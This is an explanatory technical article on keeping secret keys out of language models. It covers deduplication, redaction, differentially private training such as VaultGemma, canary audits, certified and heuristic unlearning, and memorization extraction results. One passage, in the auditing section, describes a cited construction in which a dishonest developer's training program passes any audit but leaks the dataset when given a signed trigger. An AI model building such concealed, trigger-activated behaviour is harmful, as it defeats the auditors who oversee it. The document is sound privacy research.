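Deduplication makes a model less likely to memorize a key, but does not guarantee that it won't. The measured reductions are averages over many strings, and the method does not limit how strongly a model memorizes the one copy that remains. Lee and colleagues say that deduplication is not sufficient for data such as bank passwords.

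Redaction can give a much stronger result. If a developer deletes every copy of a random key before training, the model is as safe for that key as a reference model retrained without it, with no ε or δ to allow for. This result doesn't cover keys that the scanner failed to recognize or that still have copies in the training data.

A developer can make missed copies less likely by searching the training data for every key the scanner detects. If the scanner recognizes a key in one configuration file because a label precedes it, a plain text search will find the same string in other files where the scanner might have missed it. This works best before deduplication, which might discard the only file with the label. The search will not find copies that are encoded or split across lines, or keys that the scanner missed everywhere.

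If the developer publishes the cleaned corpus, the key's owner can also search it for the key instead of trusting the scanner. The owner still has to trust that the developer trained the model only on that corpus.

Cleaning the data does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on the key. As Chu and colleagues point out, the developer would have to retrain the model on the cleaned data to benefit.

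## What does differential privacy guarantee for a single key?

Scanners miss some keys, and deduplication usually leaves one copy of whatever it finds. Differential privacy (DP) can protect a key that remains after both, because it limits how much a model can learn from any one record, whether or not the developer knows that the record contains a key.

Differential privacy uses the same two inequalities as certified unlearning. Let U be the model trained on all the data and R the model trained without one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if U and R satisfy both inequalities for every dataset and every choice of record. The bound for one random key therefore still applies, so if a single record contains the only copy of a random 128-bit key, an attacker with the finished model can guess the key with probability at most e^ε × 2⁻¹²⁸ + δ.

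### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Google used it to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. At the time, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start.

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of examples. This is a list with one number per weight, showing how a small change in that weight would change the model's error. DP-SGD changes how the program builds and uses the gradient:

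1. The program draws a random batch, including each example independently with a small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length is greater than a limit C, the program scales it down to C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
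5. It uses the noisy sum to adjust the weights.

Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, writes the update in essentially this form, where θ stands for the weights, gᵢ for the gradient of example i and η for the size of the step:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise).

A random key is hard to predict, so it can produce a large gradient, but clipping limits how far one example can move the weights. Grammar appears in nearly every example, so its small effects on the weights add up until they far exceed the noise added during training. The effect of a key that appears in only one example doesn't build up this way.

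The noise can be smaller than one example's contribution. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a σ of about 0.61, so a sequence in the batch could push the weights further than the noise typically did in the same direction. Much of the protection comes from choosing the batches at random. The training data had 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, and an average batch had about 518,000 sequences. Each sequence was therefore in about one batch in 24,500, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

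A program called a privacy accountant turns these settings into ε and δ. For each step, it considers the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the step's result is with the record than without it. Losses add up over the run, and the accountant works out the probability distribution of the total, L. For a chosen δ, it then finds the smallest ε for which

E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))] ≤ δ,

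where E is the average over the randomness in training. It repeats the calculation with the two datasets swapped. So δ covers the rare runs in which the total loss exceeds ε. The same training run satisfies many pairs of values, and the accountant can report a smaller δ with a larger ε. The owner of a random key should usually prefer that trade, because δ makes up nearly all of the bound.

The guarantee also survives later changes to the model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that no computation on the result of a private procedure can weaken its guarantee unless the computation uses the private data again. The bound for the key therefore stays the same if an attacker compresses the weights or trains them on other text.

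### What counts as one record

The developer chooses what counts as a record, which researchers call the unit of privacy. VaultGemma's unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a key in exactly one sequence, the bound on the probability of recovering it is about one in nine billion.

Each record is one training sequence, which may hold several documents or only part of one, because the VaultGemma team packed short documents together and split long ones to fill every sequence. Twenty mentions of a key in one sequence count as one record, while a key split across two sequences is in two. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues note that repeated sequences count as separate records. A key in a single file on the web could therefore be in seven records.

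If the unit is a document, a long file counts as one record, however many sequences it fills. If the unit is a user, all of one developer's files count as one record, but a copy that someone else published is still a separate record. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of VaultGemma, say that user-level protection would be better where the data maps clearly to users. Scraped web pages seldom map clearly to users.

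The protected unit can also be the secret itself. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) group all the examples that contain a secret and limit the chance that anyone reconstructs it. Secrets with many copies would normally force the developer to add more noise throughout training. Their method instead uses the examples with overrepresented secrets less often, then calculates the noise needed. They tested it on abstracts of scientific papers, treating as secrets 100,000 uncommon words that each appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. It needed about an eighth of the noise that training on all the abstracts would have required.

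This method needs a list of the secrets and of the training examples that contain them. It suits a trading company's algorithms, which may be spread through code the company wants the model to learn. It is much less useful for an API key, because a developer who has found every copy can delete them.

### Many copies of one key

Suppose k training records contain the same key. Starting from a dataset with no copies, add the records back one at a time. Each addition multiplies the attacker's maximum chance of success by e^ε and adds δ. After k additions,

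Pr[the attacker names the key] ≤ e^(kε) × 2⁻¹²⁸ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With VaultGemma's ε and δ, the first term is negligible for up to a few dozen copies, but the second grows about sevenfold with each additional copy.

| Sequences containing the key | Upper bound on recovery in one guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.8% |
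| 12 | 46% |
| 13 | over 100% |

With 13 copies, the bound is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Two files containing the key would exceed that number if the team happened to sample each one seven times. Weak secrets lose their protection with fewer copies. For a password with 20 bits of randomness and an attacker with 10,000 guesses, the bound rises from about 7% with one copy to about 52% with two.

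A bound above 100% means the proof failed to give a guarantee, not that the model leaks the key. The formula has to hold for every private procedure with the same ε and δ, including ones much worse than DP-SGD. Ganesh derives a tighter guarantee by analyzing DP-SGD itself. In his test case, with δ fixed at 10⁻⁶, the ε for a group of k records stayed close to k times the ε for one record, even when it reached about 50.

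If VaultGemma's ε grew at the same rate, 13 copies would give an ε of about 26 with δ still at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound for a 128-bit key would remain near one in nine billion and would hardly change until the key had more than 30 copies. This is a rough estimate, because VaultGemma's batches and number of steps were very different from those in Ganesh's test. The calculation can also give wrong results for large groups. When Ganesh and colleagues ran it for secrets with about 100 copies, a total that should have been exactly 1 sometimes came out above 20,000, so they used a looser but more stable bound.

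Experiments also show that a model can fail to learn something even when the simple bound allows it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At an ε of 13 or less, the model did not learn facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. They used only five facts at each frequency, so the result is weak evidence about how many copies a larger model would need to learn a fact.

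### What VaultGemma remembers and what privacy cost it

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues ran the standard memorization test, with 50-token prompts and continuations, on about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data. They found no exact matches and no near matches that differed by 10% or less. The earlier Gemma models they compared, which were trained without differential privacy, had all memorized a detectable amount.

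The guarantee protects heavily copied strings least, and a random sample contains few of them. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead uses about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model trained on the same mixture of data, reproduced 10.9%, but it is twice as large, so its size may explain some of the gap.

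Some of the 7.6% could be text that a good model can predict without having seen it, but one case is much harder to explain that way. Given the first 20 hexadecimal digits of a SHA-1 hash, VaultGemma produced the remaining 20. Those digits are 80 bits of effectively random text, so the model must have learned them from its training data. The result is consistent with the guarantee, since nobody outside Google knows how many of VaultGemma's training sequences contained the hash. But it shows that a model trained with differential privacy can memorize a string much like a key.

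Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized but non-private Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for GPT-2. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible ending for a passage, it scored 39.1%, below both Gemma 3 1B at 61.0% and GPT-2 at 47.9%. Sinha and McKenna judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

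Ramesh and colleagues found a similar loss when they asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the individual claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though its training data was older than the articles. The limit that keeps a rare key out of the weights also keeps out rare facts, because DP-SGD applies it to both.

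Much weaker noise may still reduce memorization. Ganesh and colleagues trained models with the Gemma 2 design and found that a small amount of noise greatly reduced verbatim copying with little effect on quality. Most of the text still copied at higher noise levels was predictable, such as "6789" after "12345". A developer who can't accept VaultGemma's loss of quality might reasonably choose weaker noise, but would have experimental evidence of protection instead of a useful guarantee.

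### Private fine-tuning of code models

DP-SGD is more practical for fine-tuning, because the model has already learned to write code from other data. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six code models on 25 Python repositories with ε set to 0.1, 1 or 10. Even at ε = 10, memorization of license text fell by about 70%, and memorization of import statements almost disappeared. Memorization of control-flow code, such as loops and conditions, fell by only about 20%.

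The study found no significant loss in the models' ability to write working code. With six models, though, its test could reach significance only if all six changed in the same direction, so it could easily miss a modest loss. The study also did not measure keys separately.

The guarantee for a key would be weak even at ε = 0.1, because δ was one divided by the number of training samples, a common choice. The training set had about 2 million tokens, or several thousand samples, so the bound on the probability of recovering a key is roughly one in several thousand. That is more than a million times weaker than VaultGemma's bound for one copy, despite the much smaller ε. The samples also overlapped, so a key that appeared once in the code could be in two or more of them.

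*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on its own Kotlin code with an ε of about 30. That ε is low enough for a random 128-bit key in one training example, because the first term of the bound is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The protection therefore depends on δ.

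In their tests, a membership attack ranked code from the training set above unseen code 90% of the time for the ordinary model and 61% for the one trained with differential privacy. An automated judge scored the private model's completions at 0.730, the ordinary model's at 0.753, and the model's before fine-tuning at 0.676. But the private model trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of differential privacy.

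Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling the resulting model "private" can create a false sense of security, because it may have memorized sensitive text during its initial training.

### Testing a claimed ε with canaries

A bug in the code can make a claimed ε false, so auditors test the training procedure with canaries. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor makes a set of canaries, adds a random half to the training data, and later guesses which ones the model trained on. If ε = 2 and δ is negligible, the chance of a correct guess about any one canary is at most e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. An auditor who guesses correctly for 95% of a large number of canaries has strong evidence that the true ε is at least about 2.9.

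Such audits have caught mistakes. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) tested a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 by repeatedly training small image models with and without one extra example. The results showed that the true ε was above 2.79, caused by a bug in the code.

Training a large language model repeatedly would cost too much, so auditors prefer to plant many canaries in a single run. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that the measured value is a valid lower limit on ε but may stay well below the true value, however many canaries the auditor uses. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), one-run audits of an image model trained with ε = 1 gave lower limits close to zero, and the results varied widely between runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets better results by combining measurements of the canaries throughout training,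 but this requires access to the training process.

Auditors with enough access can get much closer to the claimed ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that audits under many sets of assumptions come within 30% of it, and that the first to do so let the auditor control the canaries' gradients directly. A key's owner therefore can't assume that the true ε is far below the claimed one.

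Auditors can also plant repeated canaries, which better represent a copied key. The procedure in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) lets them choose how many times each canary appears in the fine-tuning data. They would then have to compare the result with the guarantee for that many copies, because a canary planted ten times could score high even if the ε for one record is correct.

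An audit that only submits data and inspects the resulting models cannot prove that training was private. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi et al., 2026) shows how a dishonest developer could pass any such audit with a program that trains privately unless the data contains a valid digital signature, in which case it reveals the dataset. An auditor without the signing key cannot trigger or detect this behavior.

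### Does differential privacy make unlearning unnecessary?

If a key appeared in only one of VaultGemma's training sequences and its owner asked Google to remove it, Google could leave the model unchanged and still meet the definition of certified unlearning. Differential privacy already guarantees that the model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one trained without that sequence.

The guarantee can protect many key owners at once. If a corpus held 543,699 keys, the number Truffle Security found in The Stack v3, and each appeared in two training sequences, then under VaultGemma's guarantee an attacker with one guess at each key would have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting any right. Copies are less evenly spread in real leaks, and a handful of keys with a dozen copies each would be enough to make that bound useless. Deduplication helps because each copy it removes makes the proven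 bound for that key about seven times smaller.

The claim that differential privacy replaces unlearning is largely correct for rare, random keys, provided δ is tiny. Hiding that the key was ever in the data also requires a small ε. For widely copied keys, the claim fails, or is at least unproven until someone runs the tighter calculation for the model in question.

A developer also has to choose differential privacy before training, and most language models already in use were trained without it. Adding it later means retraining from scratch. A developer who knows which key to remove can instead delete it from the data and retrain normally, which gives exact unlearning without VaultGemma's loss in ability.

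## Which removal methods come with a proof?

A company that trained a model on a key without differential privacy can still achieve exact unlearning by retraining without the key. This takes nearly as much computation as the original training. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) timed training runs and found that the time was proportional to the number of examples, so leaving out one file in a billion saves about a billionth of the work. Even VaultGemma, a small model by current standards, had 13 trillion tokens of training data. The company must also repeat every later stage, such as fine-tuning for chat, because those stages started from the weights it is replacing. It can collect many deletion requests and retrain once, but the keys stay in the model while it waits.

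### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated). Before training, the company splits the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The models never exchange weights or gradients, so each record influences only one of them. To answer a query, the system runs all the models and takes a majority vote or averages their predictions. To remove a record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

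Checkpoints reduce the work further. The company divides each shard into slices, trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the weights before it adds each slice. To remove a record, it goes back to the weights saved just before that record's slice and retrains from there without the record. On average this saves at most a third of the work of retraining the shard, however many slices there are. With 20 shards and 50 slices, removing one randomly placed record takes about a thirtieth of the work of full retraining. This is exact unlearning, because none of the final models was trained on the record.

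A key with many copies defeats the saving. If k copies fall into S shards at random, the company can expect to retrain a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ of the shards. With 20 shards, the figures are:

| Copies of the key | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

The checkpoints also help less, because retraining in each shard has to start from the earliest copy. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears once the number of removed records exceeds about three times the number of shards, which is 60 here. One widely copied key could reach that number, as could 60 owners with one copy each if the company handles their requests together.

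They also suggest putting the records most likely to be removed into shards of their own. For keys, these records might be configuration files that the developer has not already redacted.

Sharding also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only part of the data. With 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single model had the right label among its top five guesses 92.87% of the time. Sharded models scored about 16 points lower on average with voting and about 12 points lower with averaged predictions. A language model split into 20 shards would be 20 models, each trained on 5% of the text, and every query would have to run through all of them.

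In a test with 10 shards and a smaller image collection, starting every shard from the same pretrained model narrowed the gap to about 4 points for the top guess. This doesn't help remove a key in the pretraining data, because every shard would start from a model already trained on that key.

### The Newton step for convex models

Certified unlearning with a moderate ε still protects a random key if δ is tiny. Bourtoule and colleagues reject certified unlearning with any nonzero ε because the removed record could still have some influence, but this objection is therefore weak for a random key.

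Guo and colleagues designed their certified method for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add the results. A penalty λ on large weights makes the training loss strongly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, w*, which training finds.

At the lowest point, the gradients of all the records and of the penalty cancel out. Removing one record upsets the balance by Δ, which is that record's own gradient plus its share of the penalty. The Newton step corrects for this:

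w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining records, a matrix that describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Multiplying Δ by the inverse of H gives the move to the new lowest point, provided the curvature stays the same along the way. In least-squares regression it does, so one step gives exactly the retrained model. In logistic regression the curvature changes, and the step misses slightly. The gradient at the true lowest point would be zero. After the step, for n records with feature vectors no longer than 1, its length is at most

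1 / (λ²(n − 1)).

With a million records and λ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.01.

Even a small leftover gradient could reveal something about the removed record, so Guo and colleagues hide it with noise. During the original training, they add a term bᵀw to the loss, where w is the model's weights and b is a random vector. If the leftover gradient is u, the weights after removal exactly minimize the loss with b − u in place of b. When u is small compared with the typical size of b, b and b − u are about equally likely to be drawn, so the weights don't reveal whether the company retrained or took the shortcut.

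If the noise is Gaussian, its standard deviation is c times the limit on the leftover gradient, divided by ε, where δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). Lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ therefore takes only about 40% more noise, which helps the owner of a random key.

The proof fails for neural networks because their loss isn't convex. The loss can have many low points, and retraining may end at a different one from the original run, so knowing how the nearest low point moved is little help in predicting the retrained model. The argument about noise also requires a given tilt to determine a single model, but it no longer does. The curvature may be zero or negative in some directions, so the Newton step could be enormous or lead uphill.

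The Hessian's size is another problem, because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. The limit on the leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the company eventually has to retrain anyway.

A second Newton step makes the approximation much more accurate. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies logistic regression as the number of weights p grows along with the data. The error shrinks like 1/√p after one step and like 1/p^1.5 after two. The loss still has to be convex. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that Guo and colleagues handle nonlinear models by extracting features with a network trained either on public data or with differential privacy.

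### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do not try to predict where retraining would end. They add enough noise that it hardly matters where the model started. In the version called model clipping, the company takes the original weights x and repeats the update

x_new = clip(x − γ(g + λx), C) + noise,

where g is the gradient on a batch of retained data, γ is the step size and λ again penalizes large weights. The clip operation scales the list of weights down to length C if it is longer than that.

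Suppose the company ran these steps twice, once from the original model and once from a model retrained without the key. After clipping, the two sets of weights are at most 2C apart, and the noise partly hides the difference. Each further step hides more of it, multiplying δ by a constant smaller than one for a fixed ε. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation C and ε = 1, the constant is about 0.51, so 18 steps bring δ below 10⁻⁵ and 35 steps bring it below 10⁻¹⁰. The company can then fine-tune on the retained data without noise, and the guarantee still holds because the fine-tuning doesn't use the key.

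The proof makes no assumptions about the loss function, and the original training can use any algorithm. The proof compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), which builds on this method, uses the same comparison. This guarantee is enough to protect a key, but it doesn't ensure that the model is useful, since a procedure that replaced every weight with a random number would also meet it.

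The method is hard to scale because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. In the example above, the noise from one step would be about 140 times as long as the clipped weights for a network with 20,000 weights, and about 32,000 times as long for one with a billion. Cutting the noise on each weight to a quarter would barely help, and reaching a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ would then take more than 200,000 steps. A second version clips the gradients instead and can use less noise per step, but Koloskova and colleagues still list models with very many parameters as a limitation.

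Sarmasarkar and colleagues show the same trade-off on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Model clipping took 40 noisy steps to reach ε = 1 with a noise level of 0.1, but 4,041 steps to reach ε = 100,000 with a noise level of 0.001. An ε that large guarantees nothing, even for a 128-bit key, though their audit detected no trace of the removed images at either setting.

Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the training data with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy steps, always fewer than 100, first ruined the model's accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored it faster than training from scratch. On a ten-category image test, the larger network took 3 passes through the data to regain 30% accuracy, compared with 6 for retraining, and 24 passes to reach 50%, compared with 30. The relative saving shrinks as the accuracy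 target rises, and the researchers accept that retraining may be better for a company with enough computing power.

Their largest test used ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on public photographs. They froze it, added a small three-layer network on top, and removed data only from the small network. On CIFAR-100, this reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining the small network. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part never trained on the removed images. A language model's base has usually trained on the key, so freezing the base would leave the key in the weights.

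### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

A company can also go back to a point late in training and repeat only the last part without the key. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) loads a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of training, trains for K steps on the retained data, and adds Gaussian noise to the final weights. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the company can reconstruct one by solving for the weights at each earlier step in turn.

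The checkpoint has already learned from the removed data, so this is not exact unlearning unless K = T, which is full retraining. The noise has to cover the remaining difference. Its standard deviation is

σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε),

where m of the n training records are removed, G is the largest gradient any record can produce, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. When m is much smaller than n, h(K) is approximately aᵀ − aᴷ. Here a is 1 plus the step size times L, the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two training runs.

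A key is in a tiny fraction of the data, so m/n is small, which lowers the required noise. But aᵀ grows exponentially with the length of training, and rewinding reduces the noise very slowly, as Mu and Klabjan acknowledge. If a is 1.002 and training takes 3,600 steps, rewinding halfway reduces the required noise by less than 3%, and rewinding 90% of the way only about halves it. With a convex loss, training runs converge on the same lowest point, and the required noise can fall exponentially with more steps.

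The proof assumes that G and L are finite and known, and that every training step uses the whole dataset with the same step size. Koloskova and colleagues argue that requiring a known L effectively rules out modern neural networks. To get closer to the assumptions, Mu and Klabjan replaced the usual activation functions with smooth ones and left out batch normalization, a standard training aid. They still used large batches instead of the full dataset and estimated G and L from samples. They acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise.

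The largest model tested was a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, about a ninetieth the size of VaultGemma. It classified photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, and about 2% of the data was removed. Rewinding 19% of the training took 0.91 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original run.

They measured accuracy by how often the model scored a random photograph from one category above a random one from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The score on test photographs was 0.984 before removal and between 0.927 and 0.962 after it, depending on how far they rewound. Retraining without noise gave 0.984. But they fixed the noise at 0.01 for these tests instead of setting it to the level the formula requires for a chosen ε. They say that their method and the two certified methods they compared it with kept reasonable accuracy only at very high ε, which "may not be used in practice",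 so the modest loss of accuracy doesn't come with a useful guarantee.

### When rounding breaks the proof

All these proofs treat weights as exact real numbers. Computers store them with limited precision and round after every operation, so the model a company releases differs slightly from the one in the proof. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ExecCert, a way of checking the released weights themselves.

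The danger is greatest when a company handles one deletion after another. Many fast methods keep running totals computed from the training data and subtract each deleted record's contribution. Every subtraction adds a rounding error, so the stored totals drift from the true totals for the retained data, and a model that fits the stored totals perfectly can still be wrong.

ExecCert can check the condition that an existing proof relies on, such as Guo and colleagues' limit on the leftover gradient, using the actual stored weights. It can also limit the distance between the released model and the retrained one without computing the retrained one. In ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the retrained weights θ* solve an equation Hθ* = B, where H and B come from the retained data. Let θ be the released weights and P an approximate inverse of H. If the length of P(B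 − Hθ) is at most r, and I − PH can stretch a vector by at most a factor q below 1, where I is the identity matrix, then

distance from θ to θ* ≤ r / (1 − q).

The program rounds every intermediate result in the unfavorable direction, so the final limit holds despite rounding. If the limit is within a tolerance chosen beforehand, the company can release the model. Otherwise it has to repair the model and check again. A distance limit alone doesn't make two models indistinguishable, but adding suitable random noise on a scale fixed in advance can.

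In a stress test, a check against the stored totals passed nearly all the models outside the tolerance, while ExecCert passed none. Of the 7,293 models within the tolerance, the faster version of ExecCert certified only 4,838 on the first attempt, while a slower version that rebuilt its evidence each time certified 99.97%. Applying ExecCert to Guo and colleagues' method moved the point at which the company must retrain by up to four requests. The researchers also showed that BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, could not represent any set of weights that met their tolerance, though another 16-bit format could.

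In the experiment with a large language model, the researchers froze all of the roughly 3 billion weights in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They certified deletions only from a safety classifier that takes the model's internal features as input and has 3,073 weights, about a millionth as many as the model. If the model memorized a key before it was frozen, the retrained reference contains the key too, because it uses the same frozen model. The classifier could therefore pass every check with the key fully intact. Zhao and colleagues say that their reusable evidence doesn't scale to large trainable blocks, and that being close to the reference in this sense doesn't establish that a model has forgotten the meaning of the data.

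### What the forget set alone cannot achieve

Every certified method above uses the retained data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* reports that most practical unlearning methods for language models take less compute because they use only gradients computed on the forget set, and it calls these methods local. A typical one is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce the text in the forget set.

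The paper's theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage penalizes moving away from the previous weights. The models end up with slightly different weights, and then both unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. After enough steps, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

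A(1 + ρ)²ᵗ,

where t is the number of steps and A and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data and the models. Gradient ascent pushes a model away from the bottom of the bowl, and the farther up the side it is, the harder the push, so two models that start at different points move apart at a growing rate. With ρ = 0.1, the growth factor for the squared difference is nearly 14,000 after 50 steps. The two models therefore can't both stay close to a single retrained model.

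Retraining in a different order would also give a different model, so it is fair to compare each unlearned model with its own reference. Even so, a long enough run of gradient ascent must leave at least one unlearned model far from its reference, because the two references are a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. The theorem is less informative when a company stops after a few steps.

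The researchers fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether each model learned the refusals first, second, third or last, then tried to unlearn them in short runs of gradient ascent and two related methods. Results for the different orders diverged within a few steps. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but by 2.9 when it had learned them last. The effect of unlearning on mathematics scores also differed by more than 20 percentage points between some orders.

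In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals came last in training. A key from the most recent fine-tuning data might be similarly slow to unlearn, although refusals are a poor proxy for random strings. The experiments are good evidence that training order matters, but the researchers did not compare the unlearned models with retrained ones, so the results don't show how far any model was from that reference.

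The paper concludes that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties when a model was trained in stages:

- It works without knowing the order in which the model learned its data.
- It gives the same behavior as retraining.
- It uses only gradients from the forget set.

The theorem establishes this conflict only for gradient ascent on linear models, and the evidence for language models is experimental. The paper explicitly leaves open methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified procedures with greater access to the model or data, so it doesn't rule out SISA, noisy fine-tuning or rewinding. The owner of a random key also needs a weaker guarantee than equivalence with retraining, so the result doesn't prove that a local method must leave the key recoverable.

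### Finding every copy

All of these guarantees cover only the forget set the company supplies. If the company misses a copy of the key, any of the methods can fail to remove the key while the certificate remains valid. In SISA, the models trained on other shards may still contain the key. Noisy fine-tuning and rewinding continue training on the retained data, so they could restore a key that the noise had destroyed.

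The search is easier for a removal request than for secret scanning, because the owner can supply the exact string and the company doesn't have to recognize it as a key. But the company must still have all the data from every stage of training.

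## How do the unlearning methods used on language models treat a key?

A company that can't afford to retrain, or no longer has all its training data, can alter the finished model until it stops producing the key. Most unlearning methods that researchers have tried on large language models work this way. These methods are heuristic, which means that researchers measure the altered model's behavior but don't prove anything about what remains in its weights.

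### Gradient ascent and the retain term

Suppose a training file contains some text x followed by a key y, and let p(y | x) be the probability the model gives the key after that text. Ordinary training minimizes −log p(y | x), which makes the key more likely. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimizes

log p(y | x).

This loss has no lowest value. A model that never saw a random 128-bit key would give it a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸, but the loss keeps falling as the probability drops below that level, so minimizing the loss doesn't make training stop there. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for a simple classifier, the training steps stay the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer, so the model keeps moving away from its starting point at a steady rate.

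In language models, gradient ascent can cause what researchers call catastrophic collapse, in which performance on other tasks quickly drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish. It was tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to a retrained model at the sixth step and then got much worse. The best step to stop at varied between cases without a clear pattern.

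Most methods limit the damage by also training on text the company wants to keep. If r is a passage from the retain set and w is a weight the company chooses, the loss becomes

log p(y | x) − w × log p(r).

The second part is called a retain term. Some methods instead penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions on retained text have moved from the old model's.

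A retain term doesn't make the result equivalent to retraining, which involves no ascent at all. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked out the difference for linear regression. For a single removed example, their formula implies that the unlearned model's error on it is

1 / (1 − ρk/n)

times the retrained model's error. Here n is the number of training examples, ρ is the strength of the ascent, and k measures how distinctive the removed example is compared with the retained data. If ρk/n is 0.5, the error is twice what it should be. A random key resembles nothing else in the data, so this kind of overshoot could be large for keys, although the formula is only approximate for neural networks.

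### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the ascent as the model forgets. If p is the key's current probability and p₀ its probability before unlearning, the loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive number that the company chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by

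2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β),

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as p falls. With a very small β, NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that could forget 10% of the authors, pass the benchmark's test of forgetting and still preserve most of the model's abilities. The test compares the unlearned model's answers with a retrained model's. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass, but it means only that the test didn't detect a difference between the two sets of answers.

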